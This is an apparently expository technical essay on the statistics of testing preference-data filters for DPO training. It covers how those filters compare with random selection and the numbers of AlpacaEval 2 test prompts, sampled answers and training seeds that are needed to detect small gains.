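The random score also comes from a single draw and a single training run. In both instruct columns, every filter beats it by at least 2 points, including Low-Gap, which follows nearly the opposite principle to BeeS. Each of these filters may be useful, but an unlucky random draw would produce the same pattern, and only more draws can separate the two explanations. For the Mistral and Qwen models in the same paper, Deng and colleagues report scores for the initial model, the full dataset and BeeS, but not for a random subset.

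### Smaller margins over random selection

Qi and colleagues, whose filter keeps the smallest implicit margins, also include a random 10% of each dataset. Their AlpacaEval 2 win rates for DPO show a lead over random selection in all eight comparisons:

| Dataset | Length-controlled: random → filtered | Gain | Raw: random → filtered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.58 → 17.92 | 1.34 | 15.49 → 16.74 | 1.25 |
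| Skywork | 19.60 → 20.56 | 0.96 | 18.57 → 19.38 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | 17.53 → 18.41 | 0.88 | 17.49 → 19.52 | 2.03 |
| RLHFlow | 18.57 → 19.85 | 1.28 | 18.13 → 19.44 | 1.31 |

The gains are consistent in direction but small. Without pairing, the standard error of a difference between two such win rates is about 1.9 points, so seven of the eight gains are smaller than one standard error. The eight comparisons also use the same 805 prompts, and each dataset contributes only one pair of trained models. Reward models trained on the same subsets beat random selection by somewhat more on RewardBench, from 1.3 points with RLHFlow data to 4.0 with Skywork data. In an additional test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the lead was 2.5 points.

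Random selection was also narrowly the strongest of the other 10% filters in the DPO experiments. Its length-controlled win rate, averaged over the four datasets, was 18.1%. ZIP, a filter that prefers text that is hard to compress, reached 18.0%. DiverseEvol, which picks examples unlike those it has already chosen, reached 17.4%, and the version of Selective DPO that Qi and colleagues built reached 17.2%. Beating several published filters can therefore look like a demanding test but show little, if none of those filters does better than random selection.

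The natural control for the published Selective DPO is a random half of UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues don't list it among the baselines for their main comparison, which are DPO on the full dataset, other training methods such as IPO, KTO and SimPO, and two treatments for noisy labels. Their exploratory experiment is a partial substitute because it tracks scores during training. A model halfway through one randomly ordered pass has seen a random half of the pairs, in as many steps as a filtered run takes. But its learning rate may still be high at that point, and its scores came from a reward model. A separate run on a random half, with its own learning-rate schedule, would be a cleaner test and take no more compute than the filtered run.

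### Length-only and reversed filters

Long responses tend to have large implicit margins, so a filter based on those margins may partly select for length. If the judge also favors long answers, such a filter can raise the win rate without improving the answers. The baseline for detecting this selects pairs only by length, keeping those with the longest responses.

Qi and colleagues compared their filter with a length baseline for reward models trained on Skywork. The longest 10% of pairs scored 73.0% on RewardBench, random pairs 71.9% and the filtered pairs 75.9%. Selecting by length therefore gained about 1 point over random pairs, compared with 4 points for their filter. However, the longest 10% is an extreme group, while the pairs their filter chose were only about 7% longer than average. A closer control would draw random pairs with the same distribution of lengths as the filtered ones.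 The test covers only reward models, so it doesn't show how much length contributes to the AlpacaEval 2 scores. A length baseline would be most useful for Selective DPO, which favours longer responses.

Reversing a filter means keeping the pairs it ranks lowest. If the reversed filter does equally well, the ranking is not responsible for the gain. Deng and colleagues report reversals for each single margin, though not for BeeS itself. One of those margins is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, using the prompt-helpfulness score behind Low-Gap. On UltraFeedback, keeping the pairs with the largest differences gave a win rate of 72%, and the reversed filter gave 55%. On TL;DR, keeping the largest differences gave 1.75%, and the reversed filter gave 55%, which beat random selection. Anyone who had tested that score only on UltraFeedback would have adopted a filter that performs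 very badly on TL;DR.

Beating the reversed filter is not enough to show that a new filter helps, because both can do worse than random selection. On TL;DR, filtering by implicit margin beat the reversed filter by 11 points, but both did worse than random pairs.

### Random selection when the model writes its own responses

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough comparison with random selection in preference training. It studies online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. The paper compares an active method of choosing which pairs to send to the judge with a baseline that picks them at random. The active method first picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, measured by how improbable its own responses are on average. Among those prompts, it picks the pairs of responses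 with the largest gap in implicit reward.

Both methods started from the same model, received the same number of labels and trained for 625 steps. The prompts came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples for each setting. Oh and colleagues used judges of very different quality: DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, a reward model trained for safety; and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. In each setting, the judge that labelled the training pairs also scored the trained model. The win rate compares the trained model with the model before DPO, so 50% means no improvement.

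Each cell gives the win rate for random selection and then for active selection, as the mean and standard deviation over three seeds:

| Data and judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 86.3 ± 12.4 / 87.5 ± 6.7 | 60.2 ± 4.9 / 60.5 ± 6.0 | 54.9 ± 19.9 / 75.9 ± 20.2 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 73.7 ± 38.7 / 96.5 ± 0.3 | 97.9 ± 1.3 / 96.7 ± 1.4 | 78.9 ± 32.3 / 97.4 ± 0.4 |
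| Harmlessness, Skywork | 77.1 ± 2.8 / 72.7 ± 2.2 | 60.9 ± 3.2 / 61.5 ± 1.7 | 73.6 ± 2.9 / 72.7 ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9 / 78.5 ± 5.2 | 85.1 ± 1.2 / 66.4 ± 1.0 | 68.5 ± 2.2 / 65.1 ± 3.1 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 96.1 ± 1.3 / 91.5 ± 2.2 | 89.0 ± 0.2 / 87.7 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 2.0 / 81.6 ± 5.1 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | 92.5 ± 2.7 / 72.0 ± 1.9 | 62.3 ± 1.3 / 64.3 ± 2.3 | 70.3 ± 7.6 / 68.7 ± 2.7 |
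| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 80.7 ± 2.0 / 43.9 ± 34.1 | 74.3 ± 4.5 / 63.1 ± 3.7 | 77.3 ± 3.5 / 62.1 ± 1.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 45.9 ± 25.8 / 53.4 ± 1.9 | 42.6 ± 22.4 / 61.5 ± 7.0 | 53.0 ± 3.1 / 56.0 ± 10.5 |

They also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on UltraFeedback with the three GPT-5 judges. Random selection scored higher than active selection with all three: 54.7 ± 0.1 against 49.0 ± 0.9 with GPT-5, 58.1 ± 2.7 against 51.6 ± 1.4 with GPT-5-mini, and 53.4 ± 1.3 against 49.1 ± 1.5 with GPT-5-nano.

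Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit. Their results with the GPT-5 judges support a stronger conclusion, since random selection scored 3 to 19 points higher than active selection in all six comparisons. The largest gap, for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, is about twenty times its standard error over the three seeds. Random selection had the higher mean in 17 of the 27 comparisons overall.

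Many of the wins for active selection come from settings in which training sometimes destroyed the model. Oh and colleagues checked for this by measuring changes in accuracy on seven standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness with the Beaver judge, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9, and rose by 0.1 under active selection. The random-selection figures would fit two of the three runs hardly changing and the third losing about 28 points. With DeBERTa as the judge, the same model lost 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 under active selection. The win rate can stay high despite such a collapse. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, it was above 70% even though all sixteen sampled responses were empty by step 500.

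Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce the risk of collapse in fragile settings, but the evidence is thin. If a collapse is defined as an average loss of more than 9 points, random selection alone collapsed in four of the 27 settings, active selection alone in one, and both in two. The setting where only active selection collapsed was Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa, where it lost 9.4 points and random selection gained 1.1. If the two methods were equally fragile, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur more than a third of the time. In the 20 settings without a collapse, random selection had the higher win rate in 16, and active selection never led by more than 2 points.

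Active selection also took longer. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection, a ratio of 20.2. The comparison gives both methods the same number of labels and training steps, but not the same computing time. If labels come from a reward model that needs little compute, a developer could process many more random pairs in the time active selection takes, and that would be an even harder baseline to beat.

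The scope is limited to one active method and models of at most 7 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues propose that random selection does well because a model's own fresh responses are already good training material. One column of the BeeS results, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on its own responses in Llama-UltraFeedback, fits this idea. A random tenth of the data gave about 90% of the improvement from the full dataset, and BeeS had a smaller lead over random selection than in any other column.

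### Random selection in instruction tuning

Researchers had already run into the same difficulty in instruction tuning, the stage before preference alignment, in which a model learns to imitate one good response to each prompt. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six published selection methods on two large collections, OpenHermes 2.5 (about a million examples) and WildChat (about 440,000). They used each method to choose 10,000 examples for training Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, then averaged the scores from tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. For comparison, they drew five random subsets for each of the four combinations of model and collection.

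Scores varied between random subsets. On OpenHermes, the five scores for Llama-3-8B ranged from 51.6 to 54.0, and those for Qwen2-7B from 57.0 to 59.3. A method no better than random selection could therefore appear to gain 2 points if it were compared with only one low-scoring random subset.

Testing six methods in four settings gives 24 comparisons. The method beat all five random subsets in five comparisons, lost to all five in ten, and fell in between in nine. A method no better than another random draw would beat all five about one time in six, or four times in 24, and would lose to all five equally often. Five wins are therefore close to chance, while ten losses suggest that several methods were harmful.

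Xia and colleagues also ran a Mann-Whitney significance test for each method, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores. All the p-values were between 0.30 and 0.92, from which they concluded that the methods do not beat random selection. That conclusion is too strong because the test compared scores across different tasks. Scores for the same model range from below 40 on one task to above 80 on another, which makes a difference of 1 or 2 points between methods hard to detect. ZIP on WildChat with Qwen2-7B, for example, beat all five random subsets on average and still had a p-value of 0.31. A high p-value from such an insensitive test is weak evidence of no effect. The rankings against five random draws are more informative than this test or a single win, which could be luck.

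A simple rule tested by Xia and colleagues did fairly well. It groups similar examples and selects from each group by length in tokens. For Llama-3-8B, it beat the average random subset by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat. For Qwen2-7B, the differences were 0.1 and −0.6 points.

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested a wider range of conditions, with over 60 combinations of dataset, method and subset size. They trained Llama-7B on subsets of four instruction datasets and compared the methods with random subsets from three seeds. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA, which selects for quality and diversity, consistently beat random selection. Cherry was the best method for 5,000 examples from the Dolly dataset but the worst for 10,000, so a practitioner who relied on the 5,000-example test would have chosen the wrong method for the larger subset. Some such reversals may be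 noise, because the AlpacaEval scores use 300 prompts.

How well random selection did also depended on the benchmark. Random subsets did worst on all the datasets on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but were competitive over a wider set of tasks. Diddee and Ippolito also added a stricter control, a random subset drawn only from examples that none of the methods had chosen. If the methods find the best examples, this subset should do clearly worse than an ordinary random one. The same control would be easy to run on preference pairs.

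Selecting data often cost more than it saved. For the 52,000-example Alpaca dataset, DEITA needed about $34 of rented computing time and Cherry $111, while training on the whole dataset cost about $16. But on the largest dataset, with 196,000 examples, DEITA cost $130 and full training $216.

A later paper, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found a method that does beat random selection at scale. The method, RDS+, selects training examples that a language model represents internally in a similar way to a small set of sample questions from the tasks of interest. With 326,000 examples selected from a pool of 5.8 million, RDS+ averaged 50.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 47.5 for random selection that drew equally from each source dataset and 44.5 for plain random selection. One other similarity-based method reached 48.0, and the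 remaining methods scored below 47.5.

The 3-point gap between the two kinds of random selection matters for preference filters because UltraFeedback also draws its prompts from several sources, and a filter may unintentionally change their proportions. Comparing the filtered subset with a random subset that has the same mix of sources would show whether the gain comes from the mix or from the choice of pairs within each source.

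RDS+ also has an advantage because it selects data using examples of questions like those in the test. When Ivison and colleagues replaced those examples with real user conversations from WildChat, the average fell to 47.8, barely above balanced random selection. With questions from Arena-Hard, it stayed at 50.4. But on a newer data pool and model, selection with Arena-Hard questions scored 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. The random scores are averages over three draws, and the others come from single runs. When Ivison and colleagues included the compute used for selection, RDS+ was worthwhile only for subsets of roughly 326,000 examples or more, which is larger than most public preference datasets.

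### Why instruction results may not carry over to preference pairs

Bad data can do more damage in preference training than in instruction tuning, so removing it can also help more. A poor response in an instruction example mostly wastes training time, but a wrong label on a preference pair trains the model in the wrong direction. Xia and colleagues found that even the worst method of selecting instruction data left Llama-3-8B better than it was before training. Deng and colleagues found that training on the TL;DR pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave less than half the win rate of training on random pairs.

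Instruction and preference studies also differ in the size of the pool they filter. Xia and colleagues found that methods that worked on small, uniform datasets lost their advantage on collections of a million varied examples. Most preference datasets have fewer than 400,000 pairs, so filters for them may not have been tested at the size where that problem appears. Instruction studies measure success largely by tasks with checkable answers, whereas preference studies rely largely on a judge's opinion.

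Among the preference studies, BeeS beats random selection by 5 to 10 points, the filter of Qi and colleagues beats it by 1 or 2, and the active method of Oh and colleagues shows no advantage. Access to labels may explain part of this variation. BeeS scores pairs that already have labels, so it can discard those whose labels look wrong, whereas the active method chooses pairs before the judge labels them and so cannot remove labelling errors. In that respect it resembles selection for instruction tuning, where random selection has also been hard to beat. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by applying the same score to the same pairs with and without access to the labels.

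## How many test prompts are needed

Many reported gains from preference filters are between 1 and 4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. Its 805 prompts are usually enough to detect a gain of 4 points but far too few to detect a gain of 1.

### The standard error of one win rate

Suppose that the judge gives each answer a 1 for a win or a 0 for a loss, and that the model would win on a share $p$ of all prompts of this kind. The verdict on a randomly drawn prompt is then 1 with probability $p$. A win lies $1-p$ above the average and a loss lies $p$ below it, so the average squared distance, or variance, is

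$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The variance of a sum of $n$ independent verdicts is $n$ times the variance of one verdict, $p(1-p)$. The win rate is that sum divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$ and leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this is the standard error formula introduced earlier, which gives 1.4 percentage points for a win rate of 20% on 805 prompts.

Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. The standard error depends less on the win rate. With 805 prompts, it is 1.8 points at a win rate of 50% and 1.1 points at 90%.

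### Two models on the same prompts

A gain is the difference between two win rates, each with its own error. If the two models answer separate sets of prompts, the variances add. Two win rates near 20%, each with a standard error of 1.41 points, then give a standard error of $\sqrt{1.41^2 + 1.41^2} \approx 2.0$ points for the difference. An observed gain must exceed $1.96 \times 2.0$, or about 3.9 points, to be significant at the 5% level.

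On AlpacaEval 2, however, both models answer the same prompts, so much of the luck in the choice of prompts cancels out of the difference. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' verdicts across prompts, and both win rates are close to $p$, the standard error of the paired difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With $\rho = 0$ this is the unpaired value. With $\rho = 0.5$ it equals the standard error of a single win rate.

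The second case is typical. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, and found that on most of them the paired difference varied about as much as one model's score. A simple statistical model gives the same result. Suppose two equally good models have the same chance $u$ of answering a given question correctly. The variance of the difference on that question is then $2u(1-u)$. Suppose also that most questions are either very easy or very hard for both models, with $u$ following the U-shaped distribution Beta($p$, $1-p$). The average of $2u(1-u)$ over all questions is then exactly $p(1-p)$, which is the variance of one model's score on a randomly chosen question. This distribution also fitted the observed success rates well.

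Under the rule, the threshold for significance on AlpacaEval 2 falls from 3.9 points to $1.96 \times 1.41 \approx 2.8$ points. All of Wang's data came from tests of correctness, so this figure is useful for planning but may be too high or too low for win rates from a judge. Two models trained from the same starting point may be more alike than a typical pair, which would lower the threshold further.

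The choice of test can change the conclusion. Deng and colleagues report seven raw win-rate gains for BeeS over the full dataset, ranging from 1.8 to 5.5 points. When each comparison is considered on its own, two of the seven gains are significant in an unpaired test, and five are significant under the rule of thumb. The largest gain that Qi and colleagues report over the full dataset, 2.7 points, is almost exactly at the paired threshold.

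### The smallest gain a test can usually find

A true gain of 2.8 points would not reliably produce an observed gain of 2.8. The observed value would fall above the threshold half the time and below it half the time, so the test would miss the gain in every second experiment. For 80% power, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value only 20% of the time. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

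$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx 2.8\,\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} .$$

On AlpacaEval 2 this comes to $2.8 \times 1.41$, or about 4 points. The two uses of 2.8 are a coincidence: one is a threshold in points and the other a multiple of the standard error. Miller gives the same formula in a form that researchers can solve for the number of prompts. For a true gain of 1 point at a win rate near 20%, it is

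$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.16}{0.01^2} \approx 12{,}500 .$$

The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes, again at a win rate near 20%. The paired columns use the rule of thumb.

| Prompts | Paired: gain needed for significance | Paired: true gain found 80% of the time | Unpaired: true gain found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 805 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
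| 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 12,500 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Testing a filter usually takes far more prompts than AlpacaEval's documentation seems to suggest. In tests on the original version of the benchmark, 150 prompts separated 74 of 78 pairs of models. But win rates on that leaderboard run from about 15% to 95%, so most pairs were many points apart. A filter usually changes a win rate by a few points, and the number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

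Low power also inflates the observed gains that reach significance. If a filter's true gain is 2 points, a paired test on 805 prompts will detect it about 30% of the time. The observed gain must exceed 2.8 points to be significant, and the significant gains would average about 3.6 points. If researchers publish only significant results, the filter will appear almost twice as good as it is.

### Graded verdicts and prompt-level scores

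Because AlpacaEval 2's verdicts are probabilities, $p(1-p)$ is only an upper limit on their variance. A model with a 20% win rate would have the full variance of 0.16 if it received 1 on a fifth of the prompts and 0 on the rest, but no variance if it received 0.2 on every prompt. Real scores lie between these extremes. Miller points out that the report on the Llama 3 models used $p(1-p)$ even for fractional scores, which made some of its error bars too wide.

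The better method is to compute the standard error from the prompt-level scores. For a paired comparison, let $d_i$ be the filtered model's score on prompt $i$ minus the baseline's score on the same prompt, and $\bar{d}$ the average of these differences. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}.$$

Five invented prompts show what this does:

| Prompt | Filtered model | Baseline | Difference |
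|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Each model's scores range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so an unpaired calculation gives a standard error of 25 points for the 7-point gain. The differences between the two models' scores on each prompt vary much less, so the paired standard error is 4.7 points. Five prompts are too few for a real test, and real models' scores would seldom agree this closely, but the calculation is the same for 805 prompts.

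AlpacaEval saves the judge's preference for every prompt in a file, so anyone who has run the benchmark already has the data for a paired test. It also uses the prompt to set the random order in which the judge sees the two answers, so both models get the same order on a given prompt. This removes another source of difference between them. Readers of a paper that reports only average win rates can only use the weaker unpaired test, as *evalci* does when it reanalyses a published table of model scores.

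Length-controlled win rates need an extra step to estimate the standard error. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's preferences, then predict what each preference would have been if the two answers had been equally long. These predictions are smoother than the actual preferences, so a standard error calculated from their spread across prompts would be too small. The bootstrap is safer. Researchers draw 805 prompts at random from the original 805, allowing repeats, then refit the regression for both models and record the gain. After about a thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the recorded gains estimates the standard error. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages but allows for it with more complicated estimates such as this one.

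### A small difference near 90%

The same reasoning applies to results that seem to count against a filter. On the HH dialogues, Deng and colleagues report a win rate of 90.25% for a model trained on 2,000 pairs chosen by BeeS, and 92.00% for a model trained on the full dataset. With 400 test prompts, that is 361 wins and 368 wins.

The standard errors of the two win rates are 1.5 and 1.4 points. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, so the 1.75-point deficit is less than one standard error. Under the rule of thumb for paired differences, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the deficit is 1.2 standard errors. This test has half as many prompts as AlpacaEval 2 but about the same resolution as AlpacaEval 2 has at a win rate of 20%, because verdicts vary less when a model nearly always wins.

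The exact p-value depends on how often the two models won and lost on the same prompts, which the published totals don't show. Only prompts on which the verdicts differ carry information about which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of those prompts would be equally likely to favour either one. If the full-dataset model won everywhere that the BeeS model won and on seven other prompts, all seven differing verdicts would favour it, for a p-value of 0.016. At the other extreme, if the two models never lost on the same prompt, their 39 and 32 losses would give 71 differing verdicts, split 39 to 32, for a p-value of 0.48. The BeeS model's deficit would be significant only if the verdicts differed on nine or fewer of the 400 prompts, which is very unlikely because both models' responses were generated partly at random.

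So the result does not show that BeeS did worse than the full dataset on HH, or that it did equally well. The 95% confidence interval under the rule of thumb runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 1.0, and a developer might well care about a loss of 4 points. There is stronger evidence that BeeS did better than random selection. It scored 6 points higher than a random subset of the same size, a difference of 2.6 standard errors even without pairing.

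### Several answers to each prompt

Wang splits the variance of a score into two parts. Data noise comes from which prompts are in the test. Prediction noise comes from which answers the model happened to produce for those prompts. If $u_i$ is the model's chance of winning on prompt $i$, averaged over all the answers it might give, then

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(u_i)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[u_i(1-u_i)]}_{\text{prediction noise}} .$$

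Suppose the model answers every prompt $K$ times and the researchers average the $K$ verdicts. The average is a better estimate of $u_i$, and its variance around $u_i$ is $K$ times smaller. But $u_i$ itself stays the same. Even with unlimited answers, the researchers would know only how well the model does on these 805 prompts, and another 805 would have a different average. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula is

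$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right),$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their prediction variances. In one of Miller's invented examples, with 198 questions, ten answers to each question instead of one reduce the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6.

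How much averaging helps depends on whether prediction noise or data noise is larger. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger when two models answer the same questions, because models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard. On 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth in one comparison of two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on software engineering tasks. That setting resembles a filter experiment, where both models also start from the same weights.

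Suppose that for two models on AlpacaEval 2 the data part is half as large as the prediction part. The total paired standard error of 1.41 points then consists of 0.63 points of data noise and 1.26 points of prediction noise, which combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

| Answers per prompt | Standard error (points) | True gain found 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.9 |
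| 4 | 0.89 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.63 | 1.8 |

Sampling four answers per prompt would be about as good as testing on 2,000 prompts. It would also be cheap, since AlpacaEval reports that one evaluation costs less than $10. A true gain of 1 point would still be too small to detect reliably, partly because there is only one GPT-4 Turbo reference answer per prompt. If that reference happens to be poor, every answer the trained model writes to the prompt is compared with it, so the effect is part of the data noise, which sampling more answers does not reduce.

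When a test collects several answers per prompt, researchers should average the scores for each prompt before computing the standard error. Four answers to each of 805 prompts make 3,220 verdicts, but treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.70 points here instead of 0.89. It is also a mistake to run the whole test several times and report only the spread of the scores, because the prompts never change and so the spread contains no data noise.

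Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers less random, because doing so changes the model under test and may turn prediction noise into data noise, which averaging cannot reduce. Wang observed such a shift on a set of coding questions, where prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total noise was the same at both.

If a filter raises the chance of winning by just 0.1 percentage points on every prompt, averaging over enough answers will make that gain statistically significant. Researchers therefore need to decide separately how large a gain would be worth having.

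### Related prompts

All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent draws. Many tests break this assumption by including several questions about one text, or one question in several languages. A model that misunderstands the text is likely to get all of its questions wrong, so ten such questions tell researchers less than ten unrelated ones. Statisticians call each related group a cluster. The clustered standard error uses the total deviation in each one:

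$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{D_1^2 + D_2^2 + \dots + D_C^2} .$$

Here $C$ is the number of clusters, and $D_1$ is the sum of the deviations in the first cluster, where a deviation is a score minus the overall average. The other clusters' sums are defined the same way. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel, and the result is close to the usual standard error. In a paired comparison, the differences $d_i$ replace the scores.

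Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Precision depends on the square root of the number of questions, so a ratio of 3.05 means that the 9,622 questions in DROP give the same precision as about 1,030 independent ones.

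Alignment tests can have the same structure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether further training changed how models respond to questions about self-interest and human oversight. Each topic had 30 questions, each phrased six ways, for 180 prompts per topic. Kaplan treated the sample size for each topic as 30 and resampled whole questions, keeping all six phrasings together.

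The AlpacaEval prompts come from five older datasets, and whether to treat these as clusters depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is only about prompts from the same sources in the same proportions, the usual standard error is adequate, because a new test set would contain all five sources again. A claim that extends to other sources has to treat each dataset as a cluster, and no standard error based on five clusters is very reliable.

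### Error bars that include the judge

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that the usual standard errors are also too small because they treat the judge and the wording of its instructions as fixed, when other choices were possible. Across several applications, he found that error estimates that ignore those choices substantially understate the uncertainty.

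To measure this, Messing tested every combination of choices. The safety test used 141 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Three judge models each classified the responses eight times under each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, which took 50,760 calls and cost about $12. Messing then used a statistical model to divide the total variance among its possible sources. The largest part, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about particular items. Wording and temperature contributed less than 5% each. Messing projects that relying on a single judge would raise the variance of the safety score by 55%, and so its standard error by about a quarter.

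The ideology test is closer to a win rate, because in one version the judges chose between two responses. In that version, the identity of the judge accounted for 21% of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 30%. When the same three judges rated responses on a scale from 1 to 5, those shares were 2% and 13%. The two versions also posed the question differently, so the scoring method may not explain all of the difference.

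More test prompts do not reduce this kind of error. Suppose one judge would give a model a win rate of 22% over unlimited prompts, while the average over many suitable judges is 20%. With 100 prompts, a 95% interval from the first judge extends about 8 points on either side and will usually include 20%. With 10,000 prompts, it extends only 0.8 points and will almost never include 20%. Messing found this pattern in 4,676 human-judged matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The target was the average over three judge models and five wordings. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the target only 78% of the time.

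These corrections apply to claims about quality according to judges in general. The usual standard error does not need them if the claim is only that one model beats another according to GPT-4 Turbo with AlpacaEval's instructions. Comparing two models also removes part of the problem, because a judge that raises both scores by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. The gain still depends on the choice of judge if some judges favour the filtered model more than others do. Messing's method does not measure this interaction between judge and model, so his percentages should not be used to widen the error bar on a gain. Scoring both models with a second and third judge would measure the interaction directly.

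### Two fixed models

A paired standard error of 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 estimates how much the difference between two trained models would vary with new prompts. It doesn't measure how much the difference would vary if the models were retrained, and adding prompts or answers doesn't change that. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed and, on one question-answering test, found significant differences more often than chance in the choice of questions would produce. A paired test can therefore correctly show that a filtered model beats its baseline even when the improvement comes entirely from the training seed.

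## How many training runs are needed

Suppose a model trained on filtered pairs beats one trained on random pairs by 3 points, with enough test prompts to rule out luck in which prompts were chosen. If the researchers trained both models again with a new seed, the first might win by 5 points or lose by 1. They can measure this variation only by training each model more than once.

### What a seed changes

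In a DPO run, the seed sets the order of the pairs, and so which pairs share a training step. With LoRA, the seed also sets the starting values of some of the added weights. Some methods have further random steps. For example, *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a DPO variant that counts only a random selection of tokens from the longer response, so that both responses contribute the same number.

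Rerunning the evaluation doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, because it only collects new answers from the same weights. Those answers also vary. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated each of nine models 20 times on mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so each question is worth over 3 points. Averaging 20 evaluations would remove most of this variation, but the average would still describe a single trained model. Retraining covers both sources of variation, because each new model also generates new answers to the test prompts.

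Average accuracy can also stay stable across seeds while individual answers change. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 13 language-understanding tasks with five seeds each. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.24 points, but two models that differed only in their seed disagreed on about 5% of the questions. The standard deviation ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18 on another, so the spread on one task doesn't reliably predict the spread on another.

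### Three runs that differed only in their seed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several open models to reason in Greek. They used supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning rather than preference training, so their numbers do not carry over directly to DPO. But like most filter experiments, their comparisons used one training run for each dataset or recipe and one score for each run. None of their models clearly beat the original on accuracy. For several weeks they blamed the training data, and they built five more datasets.

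In one study, researchers trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting LoRA weights and the order of the data. The test questions were fixed and the model always chose its most probable next token, so all the variation between the runs came from training.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the required final line |
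|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

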